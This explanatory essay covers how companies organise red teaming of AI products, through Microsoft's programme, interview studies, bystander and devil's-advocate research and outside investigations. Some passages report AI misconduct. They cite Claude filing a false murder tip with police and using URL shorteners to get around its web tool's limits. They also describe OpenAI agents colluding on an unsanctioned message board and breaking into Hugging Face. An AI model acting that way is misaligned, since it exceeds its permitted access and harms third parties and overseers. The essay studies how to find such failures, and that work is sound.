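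The case against giving this work to the security department is about priorities more than skill. Security red teams have traditionally focused on harm to the organisation, such as stolen data or lost money, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. AI products can also harm their users and people with no connection to the company. For this reason, Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to draw on several professions. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red teamers, found both outlooks. Some participants described themselves as stand-ins for hackers, while those at technology companies talked more about interpreting a system's responses and how those responses affect people.

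Sinha and colleagues answer that a security team can consult psychologists, sociologists or chemists when it needs them. That would give the team the knowledge, but the security manager would still decide what to test each month, and would usually put a possible data leak ahead of a chatbot that is cold to grieving users.

One claim in their paper is also out of date. In September 2025 they wrote that AI systems acting against their developers' intentions appeared to pose very little risk, or did so only in artificial scenarios. Ten months later, Claude sent its false murder tip to a real police website with no attacker involved. They did usefully compare such cases to the way security teams plan for an employee who misuses legitimate access.

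Whether a red team belongs in the security department depends on the product. An agent that can move money or read a company's files is much like the systems security teams already protect. The case for putting the team there is weaker for a companion chatbot, whose worst failures may not involve a security breach. In either case, the company should require the team in writing to test for harm to ordinary users too, because a security department might not otherwise get to it.

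### Covering about 4% of releases

The most obvious objection to a dedicated team is that it can't test everything. Microsoft carried out nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features from July 2025 to June 2026. Its red team completed a little over 100 operations in 2025, about 4% of the number of reviews.

This is only a rough guide, because the two periods overlap by six months and one operation may cover several products. The team's first 80 or so operations covered about 100 products, or about 1.25 per operation, and at that rate the share would be 5%. An operation on a widely used model may also benefit dozens of products built on it. But testing the model alone won't reveal failures that arise only from a particular product's instructions, data and tools.

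Hiring more testers would not close the gap soon. The number of operations grew by half in a year. At that rate, the team would need about eight years to run one for each of the 2,500 reviews, assuming the number of reviews stayed the same. Few companies would pay for a red team 25 times the size of the one they have.

Supporters reply that the team should choose its targets by risk. Suppose 50 of the 2,500 releases contain a serious failure, and the team finds the failure whenever it tests one of them. If it picks 100 releases at random, it will find two of the 50 failures on average. If the company can rank its releases well enough to put 40 of the 50 among those 100, the team will find 40. To find that many by random selection, the company would need about 20 times as many staff on the team.

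The result depends on how good the ranking is. Microsoft asks employees a short set of factual questions about each product and uses the answers to decide which requirements apply. Such questions can identify a medical chatbot or an agent with access to bank accounts as risky, but they are less likely to identify a risky product that looks harmless. A questionnaire might well have rated the exercise that led to Anthropic's false tip as low risk.

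A red team can also have too few operations to cover every high-risk product. Over the same twelve months, Microsoft reviewed more than 450 cases it classed as sensitive uses, meaning they could affect someone's legal status, health, safety or human rights. Even if the red team had used every operation on a different one of these cases, it would have covered fewer than a quarter of them.

Microsoft tests the remaining releases in other ways. Its product teams do their own red teaming with tools and guidance from the specialists, and the company has a central programme of automated measurement. It doesn't report how many failures the product teams find or how their work compares with the specialists'. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether the central team tests the riskiest 4% and the rest are tested well, or whether the rest get a much weaker check.

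### What automated tools can replace

The other reply to the coverage objection is automation, since a tool can run thousands of conversations overnight and a person might get through fifty in a day. In February 2024 Microsoft released PyRIT, a free toolkit that helps red teamers write test prompts, run conversations with a product and score the answers. In April 2025 the company built it into the AI Red Teaming Agent, which lets customers run simulated attacks and produce reports during development.

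*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) lists slow execution, high cost and uneven coverage as the weaknesses of manual red teaming. It favours combining automation, for scale, with human direction. Microsoft similarly concluded in its white paper that red teaming could not be fully automated. The company found that language models could recognise hate speech but were less reliable at judging content about medicine, cybersecurity and dangerous weapons. It also wanted people to judge how a harm differs between cultures and how a distressed user would take a reply.

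Models have improved a great deal since January 2025, so the first of those reasons may be weaker now. Microsoft's 2026 report still describes the team's work as "human-led and tool-based". Two studies from late 2026 give a clearer idea of what people contribute.

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, had 71 people look for failures in an AI shopping assistant, with and without help from AI agents. The agents suggested things to try, flagged possible failures and drafted the reports. With their help, the share of attempts that produced a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and individual testers tried a wider range of approaches.

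Participants often accepted the agents' verdicts and draft reports with little change, even though the researchers had left the final decision to the participants. The agents' suggestions could also narrow what people tried next. A company that uses such tools might therefore ask testers to record their own verdicts before seeing the agents'. This would slow testers down a little, but the company is paying them mostly for their independent judgement.

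Feffer and colleagues studied the instructions that people give to automated red-teaming tools. They took five real sets of instructions, from organisations including Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. They used each version to generate 100 attacks and ran every attack against five models, for a total of 22,500 runs. The attacking model and its method stayed the same, so any differences in results between versions came from the instructions.

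The wording of the instructions made a substantial difference. Instructions that named a harm very broadly or very precisely produced more successful attacks than those in between, and short or long instructions produced more than medium-length ones. Including examples was associated with more successes, but defining the harm was associated with fewer, even though a careful manager would probably insist on a definition. Companies shouldn't necessarily drop definitions, since a higher success rate may just mean more failures of a kind nobody cares about. But two companies could run the same tool on the same model and get different results because their staff phrased the task differently.

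A tool's instructions also limit what it looks for. If the retailer tells it to find ways of obtaining improper refunds, it may find hundreds and still miss that the chatbot gives customers the wrong address for returns. *Comparison requires valid measurement* argues that people remain critical for discovering new kinds of weakness, and that heavily automated red teaming starts to resemble benchmarking. Automation is therefore most useful once a person has noticed a failure and wants to know how far it extends.

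Automation therefore only partly answers the coverage objection. Microsoft's specialists can give their tools to the teams behind the other 2,400 or so releases, and those teams can then run far more tests than they could by hand. But somebody on each team still has to decide what counts as a failure in that product, write the instructions and read the results.

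## The case for assigning a part to each discipline

Supporters of distributed roles would give adversarial work to the people who already make product decisions. An AI product can do harm through its design, its data, its wording, its permissions or the setting where people use it, and no single profession understands all of these well. A designer may notice that a reply reads like a promise, and a lawyer will know whether the company has to keep it. A red team that arrives two weeks before launch has to learn this from colleagues who knew it months earlier. Microsoft took a similar position in its 2024 transparency report, writing that "no one team or organization can be solely responsible" for getting the company to adopt responsible AI practices.

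Suppose the invented retailer's chatbot counts its 30-day refund limit from the delivery date. The courier leaves that date blank when it hands a parcel to a neighbour. The data team knows about the blanks but has only used the dates for monthly reports. The engineers' code treats a blank as "not delivered yet", so the 30 days never start. Support staff know that neighbours take in about one parcel in twenty. A fraud investigator would see that a customer could ask for delivery to a neighbour and claim the money back a year later. Anyone who had all four facts would spot the failure, but each fact is known to a different department.

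Four colleagues asking each other the right questions might find this failure in twenty minutes, but testing alone would be slower. If neighbours take in 5% of parcels and 2% of conversations concern an order more than 30 days old, the failure can occur in one conversation in 1,000. A tester would need about 3,000 random conversations to be fairly sure of seeing it.

### Asking whether to build it

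Majumdar and colleagues would start adversarial work earlier than almost anyone else. They divide an AI system's life into seven stages (inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement) and suggest questions for red teamers at each. At inception, the red team should ask whether the problem needs AI at all, who might suffer from the solution and what new problems it could create. The people who want the system also have to state what they "absolutely cannot allow it to do", which often reveals unstated assumptions.

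The retailer would benefit from asking whether refunds need AI. A customer who returns an unopened kettle after ten days is plainly entitled to a refund, and a web form with a few lines of ordinary code can grant it. The chatbot could explain the policy and collect the facts, while the code decides on the refund and pays it. A customer with a story about a late parcel could not then talk the chatbot into paying, because it would have no power to issue refunds.

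At the design stage, that change takes an afternoon. Six months after launch, a manager has probably promised the savings to someone, and the team has to rebuild the connection to the payment system, rewrite the tests and tell customers that the chatbot has lost a feature.

The argument that adversarial work takes the least effort when done early is convincing for choices that everything else depends on, such as what an agent has permission to do. It is weaker for failures that come from the model's own behaviour. People planning the product would have been unlikely to predict that Claude would use URL-shortening services to get past the limits of its web tool, so somebody had to run the model and read what it did to find out.

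Majumdar and colleagues accept this, and their questions extend well past launch. During maintenance, they want red teams to check whether the company would notice a gradual decline in the product's behaviour, and whether its alarms go off so often that staff ignore them. At retirement, they ask what will happen to the knowledge of how the old system failed, since its replacement may fail in the same way. They also cite research finding that most employees who do red teaming know little about linguistics, law, history or ethics. Companies could hire red teamers who have this knowledge, but for many it is easier to consult specialists they already employ, such as their lawyers. Majumdar and colleagues propose their framework without testing it, and concede that coordinating so many people is hard.

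### Roles for a refund agent

The table shows how the retailer might divide the work for a support agent that can issue refunds. Each discipline has one question to answer, a time to answer it and something to hand to a colleague who needs it.

| Discipline | The question | When | What it hands over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Does this job need an AI agent, and what must the agent never do? | Before anyone approves the project | To everyone: a one-page decision and a list of forbidden actions, such as refunds to a card that didn't pay for the goods |
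| Support | What do customers say when a refund goes wrong? | Before design starts, then every week after launch | To design and engineering: fifty real conversations with the names removed, then a weekly list of complaints |
| Domain expert (a refund-fraud investigator) | How would someone turn one refund into a hundred? | Before engineers set any limits, and again a month after launch | To engineering: the known tricks and the warning signs of each |
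| Legal | What does the company owe the customer, whatever its own policy says? | Before anyone settles the wording, and whenever a law, policy or market changes | To design and product: the rights the agent may not deny, by country |
| Data | Which records will the agent rely on, and where are they wrong, late or blank? | Before the agent can read them, and whenever a source changes | To engineering: a list of sources, their known errors and a contact for each |
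| Design | What will a customer believe after reading this reply? | Before engineers build the conversation | To engineering: wording for refusals and doubtful cases, tried out on a few customers, and a visible way to reach a person |
| Engineering | How much could the agent pay out wrongly before someone stops it? | Before the agent can use the payment system | To product: the agent's permissions, its spending limits, the approval step and a tested off switch |

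Some of the answers would surprise the other disciplines. In the European Union, for example, sellers are liable for faulty goods for at least two years. A chatbot that applies the shop's 30-day limit to a broken kettle follows the written policy but misinforms the customer about the law. A tester who had only the policy would mark the reply correct.

The engineers can answer their question with a calculation. Suppose the agent can pay 200 refunds an hour, at an average of $40, and nobody checks the accounts between 8 p.m. and 8 a.m. In the worst case, it pays 2,400 refunds overnight and loses $96,000. If refunds that would take the nightly total above $2,000 have to wait for a person, the most it can lose is $2,000. To set that limit, the engineers need to know from support how much honest customers claim on an ordinary night. A $2,000 limit is about right if they claim $1,500, but if they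 claim $5,000, most of them will have to wait until morning.

An approval step also limits the damage. Microsoft recommends such steps for sensitive or irreversible actions, and its office agent, Copilot Cowork, asks for the user's explicit approval before it takes a sensitive action. The retailer could have its staff approve every refund above $100. If the agent grants 1,000 refunds a week and 50 are above $100, the approvals take 100 minutes a week at two minutes each. With a $10 limit, staff would check more refunds, but people who approve hundreds a day will soon stop reading them.

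### Microsoft's responsible-AI community

Microsoft has combined specialists with part-time roles for several years. In its 2024 report, it said that more than 400 people were working on responsible AI, over half of them full-time. They included more than 140 "champions", employees in engineering and field teams who helped colleagues apply the company's rules for AI by training them, answering questions and dealing with problems as they came up. Senior leaders accountable for responsible AI chose the champions from their own organisations.

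The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, criticized the figure of 400 in *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), pointing out that almost half of these people had only part-time or occasional duties. It assumed that the group amounted to 300 full-time posts, or about 4% of the 7,133 AI employees that an outside estimate gave for March 2023. This calculation is rough, and the percentage is not a very good test of distributed roles, since a designer who shares in the adversarial work is supposed to spend most of the week designing. It would be more useful to know how many hours the part-timers had for this work and what they did with them.

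The fate of one specialist team gives critics better grounds for worry. According to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024), Microsoft dissolved its Ethics and Society team in 2023, during layoffs across the technology industry. The wider responsible AI community grew from 350 to 400 that year through a mix of new hires and existing employees who joined it. An outsider can't tell from those numbers whether Microsoft did more or less adversarial work afterwards. But a company that wants to save money could announce that safety is everyone's job and then lay off the people who worked on it full-time.

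Microsoft has since extended the work to more than 3,000 engineers through workshops on threat modelling for AI agents, according to its 2026 report. In threat modelling, a team goes through a design step by step and lists the ways it could fail or be attacked. Microsoft's version for agents covers misuse of tools, agents that gain more permissions than they should, false information planted in an agent's memory, and agents that interfere with one another. A team working on the refund chatbot might ask what happens if a customer tells it on Monday that a manager has approved all future refunds, and it still remembers this on Friday.

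Microsoft also introduced training paths for different roles in 2026, and it has written threat modelling into its security and responsible-AI rules. The rules probably matter more than the attendance figure, because they make threat modelling part of a team's work, whereas an engineer can enjoy a workshop and return to a team where nobody has time to use it. But Microsoft's experience is not evidence that distributed roles work alone, because the company has kept its central red team and central reviews throughout.

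### What security champions changed

Software companies have used a similar arrangement in security for much longer. A security champion is a member of a development team who takes on a defined share of the security work and keeps in touch with the specialists. The UK Health Security Agency's *Security champions* requires each delivery team to nominate at least one. It adds that champions need a strong interest in the subject and support from the agency but don't have to be experts. *Challenges and solutions when adopting DevSecOps* (2021), a systematic review of research on building security into software development, lists champions among its key recommendations.

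The largest body of data comes from the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a survey in which assessors interview about twenty people at each company and record which security activities it carries out. *Exploring the Shift in Security Responsibility*, by Weir, Migues and Williams, analysed 322 of these assessments, covering 211 companies over twelve years. Companies with a larger combined number of security specialists and champions tended to carry out more of the 73 activities that central security teams perform, such as setting standards and running training. The correlation was 0.69, where 1 is a perfect correlation, compared with 0.56 for the size of the central team alone.

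Synopsys, which ran the survey at the time and sells security services, reported that in a later round, companies with a champions programme scored 35% higher than those without one. It concluded that such programmes work.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Of the companies that Synopsys had assessed more than once, 69% had champions, compared with 38% of those on their first assessment. Companies that have worked on security for years are likely to have both champions and high scores, whichever came first. Larger companies also tend to have champions and do more security activities, and Weir and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between the number of activities and the number of developers. The result is also partly circular, because recruiting champions and training them are two of the 73 activities.

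Above all, the survey counts what companies do about security, which may not match how secure their products are. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2022) found that software packages with more good practices also had more reported vulnerabilities. The practices are unlikely to have caused the flaws. People who look harder find more, and a neglected package may have no reported vulnerabilities because nobody has checked it. The study's models fitted the data poorly, and it calls for better data before settling on an explanation. But a retailer whose seven disciplines all complete their tasks should likewise expect the number of known failures to rise at first.

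Tuladhar, Lende and colleagues (2021) placed a doctoral student in a software company as an ordinary engineer, who took part in all the development work while observing how the team handled security. The team's practices improved over the eight months of the study. This is more direct evidence than a survey, but it covers one team at one company, with no similar team for comparison and with a security-minded researcher working alongside the developers. That researcher did much of what a champion would do, which is encouraging for the idea but makes it hard to say how a less interested colleague would have fared.

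Companies can also lose their champions. Weir and colleagues found that at least half of their 211 companies had no champions at their latest assessment, and that many of those they could follow over time had created or abandoned a group of champions between assessments. The share of companies creating or expanding such a group fell from 51% in 2012 to 42% in 2020, but Black Duck's *Building Security in Maturity Model (BSIMM)*, a summary of a more recent round, puts it at 55% (67 of 121 companies).

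In the same analysis, Weir and colleagues found little sign that champions replace specialists. Developers and central teams both did more, although the researchers had expected central teams to do less as developers did more. They recommend that the central team leave technical security to the developers and their champions and concentrate on company-wide matters such as standards and training. For an AI product, that would suggest keeping some specialists even after every discipline has been given a part.

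### If everyone owns it

The main objection to distributed roles is that when everyone owns a task, nobody takes responsibility for it. Entrekin argues in *Who Should Own AI Risk at Your Organization?* that product, legal, privacy, public relations and marketing each have a claim to parts of AI safety, but "they can't all own them together", or nothing will get done. *Collaborative Application Security Testing for DevSecOps* (2022), which draws on practitioners' webinars, describes a similar "shared ownership problem" in software security, where developers don't want to own security and nobody is clear about who does.

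Psychologists call the underlying tendency diffusion of responsibility, meaning that people feel less obliged to act when others could act instead. John Darley and Bibb Latané demonstrated it in a 1968 experiment on New York University students. Each student sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom about the difficulties of college life with what seemed to be one, two or five other students. The other voices were recordings. In one recording, a student mentioned being prone to seizures and later began to choke and ask for help. Darley and Latané measured whether the real student left the room to get help, and how quickly.

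The main comparison involved 52 students. The last column of the table is calculated from their results, assuming that every bystander would have behaved as the students did.

| Other bystanders the student believed were listening | Sought help before the seizure ended | Sought help within six minutes | Chance that at least one bystander would seek help before the seizure ended |
|---|---|---|---|
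| None | 85% | 100% | 85% |
| One | 62% | 85% | 86% |
| Four | 31% | 62% | 84% |

The last column should worry a manager who wants to share out adversarial work. The victim was no more likely to get help in time with five bystanders than with one, because each person's effort fell by about enough to cancel out the benefit of having more people. If the retailer simply told seven departments to look out for problems with the chatbot, they might together be only about as vigilant as one, and the retailer might not realize it.

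The experiment was small, with only 13 students tested at the smallest group size and 13 at the largest, and later research has found a weaker effect. Peter Fischer and colleagues combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants in a 2011 meta-analysis. On average, people were less likely to help when others were present, by about a third of a standard deviation, which psychologists would call a small to moderate effect. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, perhaps because people recognise these more quickly. An odd reply from a chatbot is not a dangerous emergency, so the retailer has little reason to expect the weaker effect.

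Supporters of distributed roles reply that nobody had given Darley and Latané's students the job of helping. In a study published in 1975, Thomas Moriarty tested what happens when someone is given that job. A researcher left a radio on a blanket on a crowded beach and walked away, and an accomplice then stole it. When the researcher had only exchanged a few words with the person on the next blanket, four people in twenty tried to stop the thief. When the researcher had asked that person to watch the radio, nineteen in twenty did, although the beach was just as crowded.

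This answers much of the objection. A lawyer who has agreed to give the design team a list of customers' rights by 3 March has a specific responsibility, like someone asked to watch the radio. The designer is waiting for the list and will complain if it doesn't come. An instruction to "keep legal risks in mind" has no deadline, and nobody is waiting for the result. Companies that already have distributed roles should therefore check whether each one is assigned to a named person who still works there.

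Moriarty's bystanders, however, only had to watch one radio for a few minutes, and they could see it being stolen. It is harder to tell whether someone has done adversarial work well. A lawyer can meet the deadline with a list copied from the last project, and the designer may not know enough law to notice. This is more likely when the lawyer has no hours set aside for the work, and people in companies often do ethics work without pay or recognition. It helps to give the result to someone who has to use it, because an engineer who can't set a spending limit from the fraud investigator's notes will ask for better ones.

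Two teams can also do their parts well and still miss a failure that neither part covers. In the case of the neighbour's parcel, the data team could hand over an accurate list that mentions blank delivery dates, and the engineers could set a sensible nightly limit, but neither team's part includes checking what the refund code does with a blank date. The chatbot would then keep refunding year-old orders, a few each night, without reaching the limit.

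Entrekin proposes a council of department heads, led by the data protection officer or the most senior person responsible for privacy, with executives approving the larger decisions. That gives the company someone to call when departments disagree, but department heads are unlikely to know how the courier's records handle neighbours. For the retailer, it would be more useful to put the seven people from the table in a room for two hours before the engineers connect the payment system. Each would explain what they had handed over, and the others would try to think of an order that gets past it. One of them would need to own the meeting, write down every question that nobody in the room could answer, and find someone to answer it.

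## Whether testers should be independent of the people who build the product

The seven people in that meeting would be judging a chatbot they had all helped to build. The retailer invited them because each knows part of it well, but each also has a reason to judge it leniently. The engineer who set the nightly spending limit won't want to hear that it is too high, and the product manager has already promised a launch date.

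Independent testers can report bad news more easily and are more likely to try something the builders never thought of. Testers who work closely with the builders know more about how the product works and can see it while it is still easy to change. Engineers are probably also more likely to fix the problems these testers find, since they tend to do more for a colleague they know than for the writer of a long report.

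Testers are least independent when the role is distributed, because the builders do the testing themselves. A quality team is more independent because its members didn't write the code, but they work with the engineers on every release. A dedicated red team is more independent still, although Microsoft's keeps some of the benefits of closeness to the engineers by working openly with them before launch. An outside firm is the most independent.

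Testers who don't share the builders' ideas can still be subject to their power. An outside firm may bring fresh ideas but soften its report because it wants another contract. A staff tester who has read every design document may share the builders' blind spots, yet feel free to be blunt if someone outside the product team sets her pay.

### What red teamers in China described

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li of Syracuse University interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with testers. All had dealt directly with harmful AI output. The researchers found the first participants through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked them to suggest others. They excluded two people who tested AI for textile factories because that work concerned faulty cloth, not harm to users.

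Five of the 17 people were internal red teamers, and three were engineers who did red teaming alongside their main job. The rest were five university researchers, two testers from outsourcing firms, a product manager and an outside expert on risk and crisis management. Their average age was 26, and only two were women. More than half had been red teaming for less than a year, and nobody had done it for more than four years.

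Eleven participants described testing that began after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before public release. By then a serious finding can require expensive changes and delay the launch, so managers have a reason not to want one. One tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the blue team, the people who defend the system and repair its weaknesses, should win to avoid trouble later.

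Another tester worked on a weather-forecasting product. His team produced invented disaster reports, which managers at first liked enough to consider for a social media promotion. The team also paused the sensors that supplied the AI system, which exposed a basic design flaw that the defenders could not fix. The managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

Both of these testers worked for outsourcing firms, so the study's two clearest reports of pressure come from people who were already outside the company that made the product. A client can't dismiss an outside tester as it can an employee, but the tester's boss knows that the client can hire a different firm next time.

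In-house testers felt pressure too. One engineer tested an app that lets shoppers try on make-up and clothes virtually. Its early results fell short of the standard for Apple's App Store, and her colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides. Her team did have one advantage over the outsourced testers. After each test, it worked out where the problem was and how to fix it.

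Some participants had little room to find anything unexpected. A tester at a large social media company checked a bot that writes comments under users' posts. His team divided a list of forbidden keywords among its four members, and their discussions didn't go beyond the list. The outside risk expert, working on a government chatbot, received a list of four to five thousand terms and wrote prompts to see whether the bot would repeat any of them. The company's tester and the outside expert had much the same task because somebody else had decided what counted as a failure.

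That kind of list would not catch a false storm warning written in acceptable words. One of the outsourced testers said his team had surveyed users and found that older people who received false information from an AI system were unlikely to trust it again. Few other participants had used user research. When the interviewers asked whom they were trying to protect, the answers were vague, such as teenagers or "only consumers".

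The evidence that working closely with developers makes testers less creative is weaker. One participant said that red teamers who know how a model was trained become less creative because they think like the developers and try attacks the developers have already defended against. This is plausible, but he was a university researcher and may have been describing other people's teams. Automated tools might give an internal team some outside ideas, but 11 of 15 red teamers said they didn't rely on the existing tools, although they had high hopes for such tools.

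A manager can also insist too much on new ideas. The risk expert's manager assumed that engineers would have fixed any weakness already documented online, and told testers to skip those approaches and use their imagination. A company that follows this advice still needs regression tests for the old failures.

Outsiders can lack relevant knowledge. A company building a therapy chatbot brought in psychologists, who contributed sound questionnaires but weren't familiar with how generative AI works. When the chatbot asked users the same questions, they were often confused or dissatisfied, and the company had to shorten the questions. An engineer who both worked on the product and red-teamed it described the problem.

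Low status may do more to keep testers quiet than working closely with the people who build the product. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. One participant said that her managers had gradually moved the checking of AI-generated pornography from men to women after some of the men complained or left. Most companies offered no formal psychological support to people doing such work. An intern who hopes for a permanent job will find it hard to tell senior colleagues that their design is unsafe, and moving her to another department would not help much.

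These interviews can show that such pressures exist and how they work, but not how common they are. The 17 people interviewed were not a random sample, and people who recommend one another may share employers and complaints. Even in a random sample, 11 out of 17 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 41% to 83%. The group was young, worked in one country and included only one product manager, so readers get the tester's account of the boss's hint but not the boss's own account. The researchers also didn't test any products, so they couldn't check whether the testers who felt freer found more problems.

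### Experiments on people told to object

Red teamers are paid to raise objections, whether or not they think a product is dangerous. The Catholic Church created a similar job in 1587, when it appointed a devil's advocate to argue against candidates for sainthood. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted for years that such an advocate could replace someone who really disagreed, and she tested the idea in two experiments.

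She describes both in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, groups of four sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. All the participants favoured less than $150,000. The messages they saw were scripted. In some groups, one member argued for a much higher sum and seemed to believe it. In others, the same arguments came from a member whom the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate.

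Afterwards, the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter had more ideas of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate came up with more reasons for their original view.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, examined whether a devil's advocate is more useful when the group knows what she really thinks. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and each participant then suggested as many solutions as possible. Some groups had a sincere dissenter. The others had a devil's advocate who privately agreed with the group, one who believed what she was arguing, or one whose opinion nobody knew. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the advocates.

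Surprisingly, the advocate who believed her own case did not produce the benefit that the sincere dissenter did. She held the same opinion and typed the same words, and the group knew she meant them. The only difference was that the experimenter had asked her to object.

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments on devil's advocates seems at first to contradict this. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who were not. In *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk likewise report that in past research devil's advocacy outperformed expert-based approaches that involved no conflict.

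The two sets of results are mostly compatible, because Schwenk compared an assigned objector with no objector, while Nemeth's main comparison was with a sincere one. An assigned objector may well be better than none but worse than a sincere one. The outcomes also differ, since Schwenk's results concern judgments, while Nemeth counted thoughts and proposed solutions and didn't test whether groups then made better decisions. Her finding that an assigned objector can harden people's opinions is still hard to reconcile with his results.

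A later experiment suggests combining real disagreement with an assigned devil's advocate. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009), groups of three decided repeatedly how to divide money between two options. Groups were less prone to keep backing a losing choice when their members had disagreed from the start and one of them was also assigned to play devil's advocate.

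All of Nemeth's objectors used a script, so her experiments show how listeners react to an assigned objector but not whether one would think of good objections. Sunstein and Hastie, in *Creating contrarian teams*, suspect that many wouldn't, because an advocate who loses the argument has still done the job. They expect more from red teams, which have several members and can have real incentives to find mistakes. Nemeth is less hopeful and regards red teaming as another form of role-play.

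Her doubt applies only partly to product testing, where red teamers usually bring a transcript as well as an argument. If the retailer's chatbot has refunded a year-old kettle, the engineers can check by running the conversation again, so it doesn't matter whether the tester sincerely thought the chatbot unsafe. Conviction matters more when testers choose what to look for and when they have to persuade a manager that a failure is serious enough to delay a launch. A company can encourage conviction by judging its red team on whether findings lead to useful changes rather than on how many operations it completes.

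The experiments are more worrying for part-time roles, because much of that work happens before there is anything to test and the objector has only an argument. If the retailer's designers take turns playing devil's advocate, they may leave their colleagues more attached to the plan than before. The retailer would do better to ask the fraud investigator, who has seen customers cheat with late parcels and is actually worried about it. Sunstein and Hastie similarly recommend giving roles to experts who bring different knowledge. The manager should probably ask the investigator what worries her without announcing that she is there to oppose the project, given what happened to the advocate who believed her own case.

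Putting effort into an opposing argument may partly make up for not believing it. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes an investment firm whose staff, after choosing a stock, spend several days writing the case against buying it and then answer questions about it. She compares the result to "a clone of authentic dissent". This is only an anecdote about one firm, but the retailer's product manager could try the same exercise by writing four pages on why the chatbot should not handle refunds.

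### Buying independence from outside

A company that doubts its staff will be candid can bring in outsiders. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Outsiders need access to the company's systems and records whether they are investigating a known failure, as in this case, or looking for unknown ones, as a red team does.

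OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with them. OpenAI excluded the later break-in to its own systems and the quality of its investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted such inquiries to establish what motives drove an agent's misbehaviour and how training had produced them. The investigators could study the agents' reasoning, but under the agreement they could not ask how training had produced it.

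They also started with much less material than they needed. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Share of the relevant agent activity |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, about 285 by the end | Not yet measured |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | About 30%, as OpenAI later calculated |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% |

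After the first visit, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions. If OpenAI had kept to its original plan, the published report would have been based on less than a third of what the agents did. An outside tester can't count on the generosity OpenAI eventually showed, whereas an employee with the right permissions could have looked for the missing records without waiting to be invited.

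Wijk and colleagues also could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. Three people could not read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they relied for most of the reading on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents. It made mistakes, was often biased in favor of the agent it was reading about, and might have misled the investigators without their noticing.

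METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stand by their findings, but admit that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They were under a milder form of the pressure that the outsourced testers in China faced, and they deserve credit for disclosing it.

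Readers disagreed about the report's value in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning*, a copy posted to the forum LessWrong. One argued that nobody should call it independent, because OpenAI could edit it and could refuse access next time. Another thought it was limited but much better than having only the company's account. The second reader's view is stronger. OpenAI's own report covered a longer period in 37 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), while the outsiders wrote 91 pages, mostly about a single week. OpenAI says the outsiders' assessment informed its own analysis. But the critic is right that OpenAI controlled what the outsiders could see, which makes the report less trustworthy on anything the company had placed off limits.

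Outside reviewers can get changes made when they are brought in before release. In 2025, OpenAI asked METR to review how it had tested gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, for dangerous abilities. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and could suggest only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days. OpenAI reported adopting nine of METR's 17 recommendations, and METR judged that the company had at least partly addressed all six urgent ones (METR, 2025).

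One of those six shows how little an outsider can do about a refusal. METR wanted clear criteria for when a model counts as highly capable in a dangerous field. OpenAI replied that it makes a "holistic" judgment. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them. METR recorded its concern in public but had no other way to press the point.

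The other weakness of outside teams is a lack of continuity. An outside team might spend three days of a ten-day operation learning how a product works, while a standing red team that tested the previous version might need half a day. Outside testers also leave when the contract ends, as the retailer's did. Companies can reduce both problems by hiring the same firm every time, but the firm then gets used to the product and comes to depend on the client.

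### Testing insiders against outsiders

None of this research compares insiders with outsiders on the same product. In a useful trial, researchers would give each group the same version of the retailer's chatbot, the same documents and tools, and 80 hours. Judges who didn't know which group had found a failure would rate how serious it was. Six months later, the researchers would count how many of each group's findings the engineers had fixed.

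The testers would record every suspected failure as they found it, in a log that the retailer's managers couldn't open. The researchers would then measure candour by comparing the log with the final report. If insiders left out more of the serious failures than outsiders did, that would be good evidence that independence helps testers stay candid.

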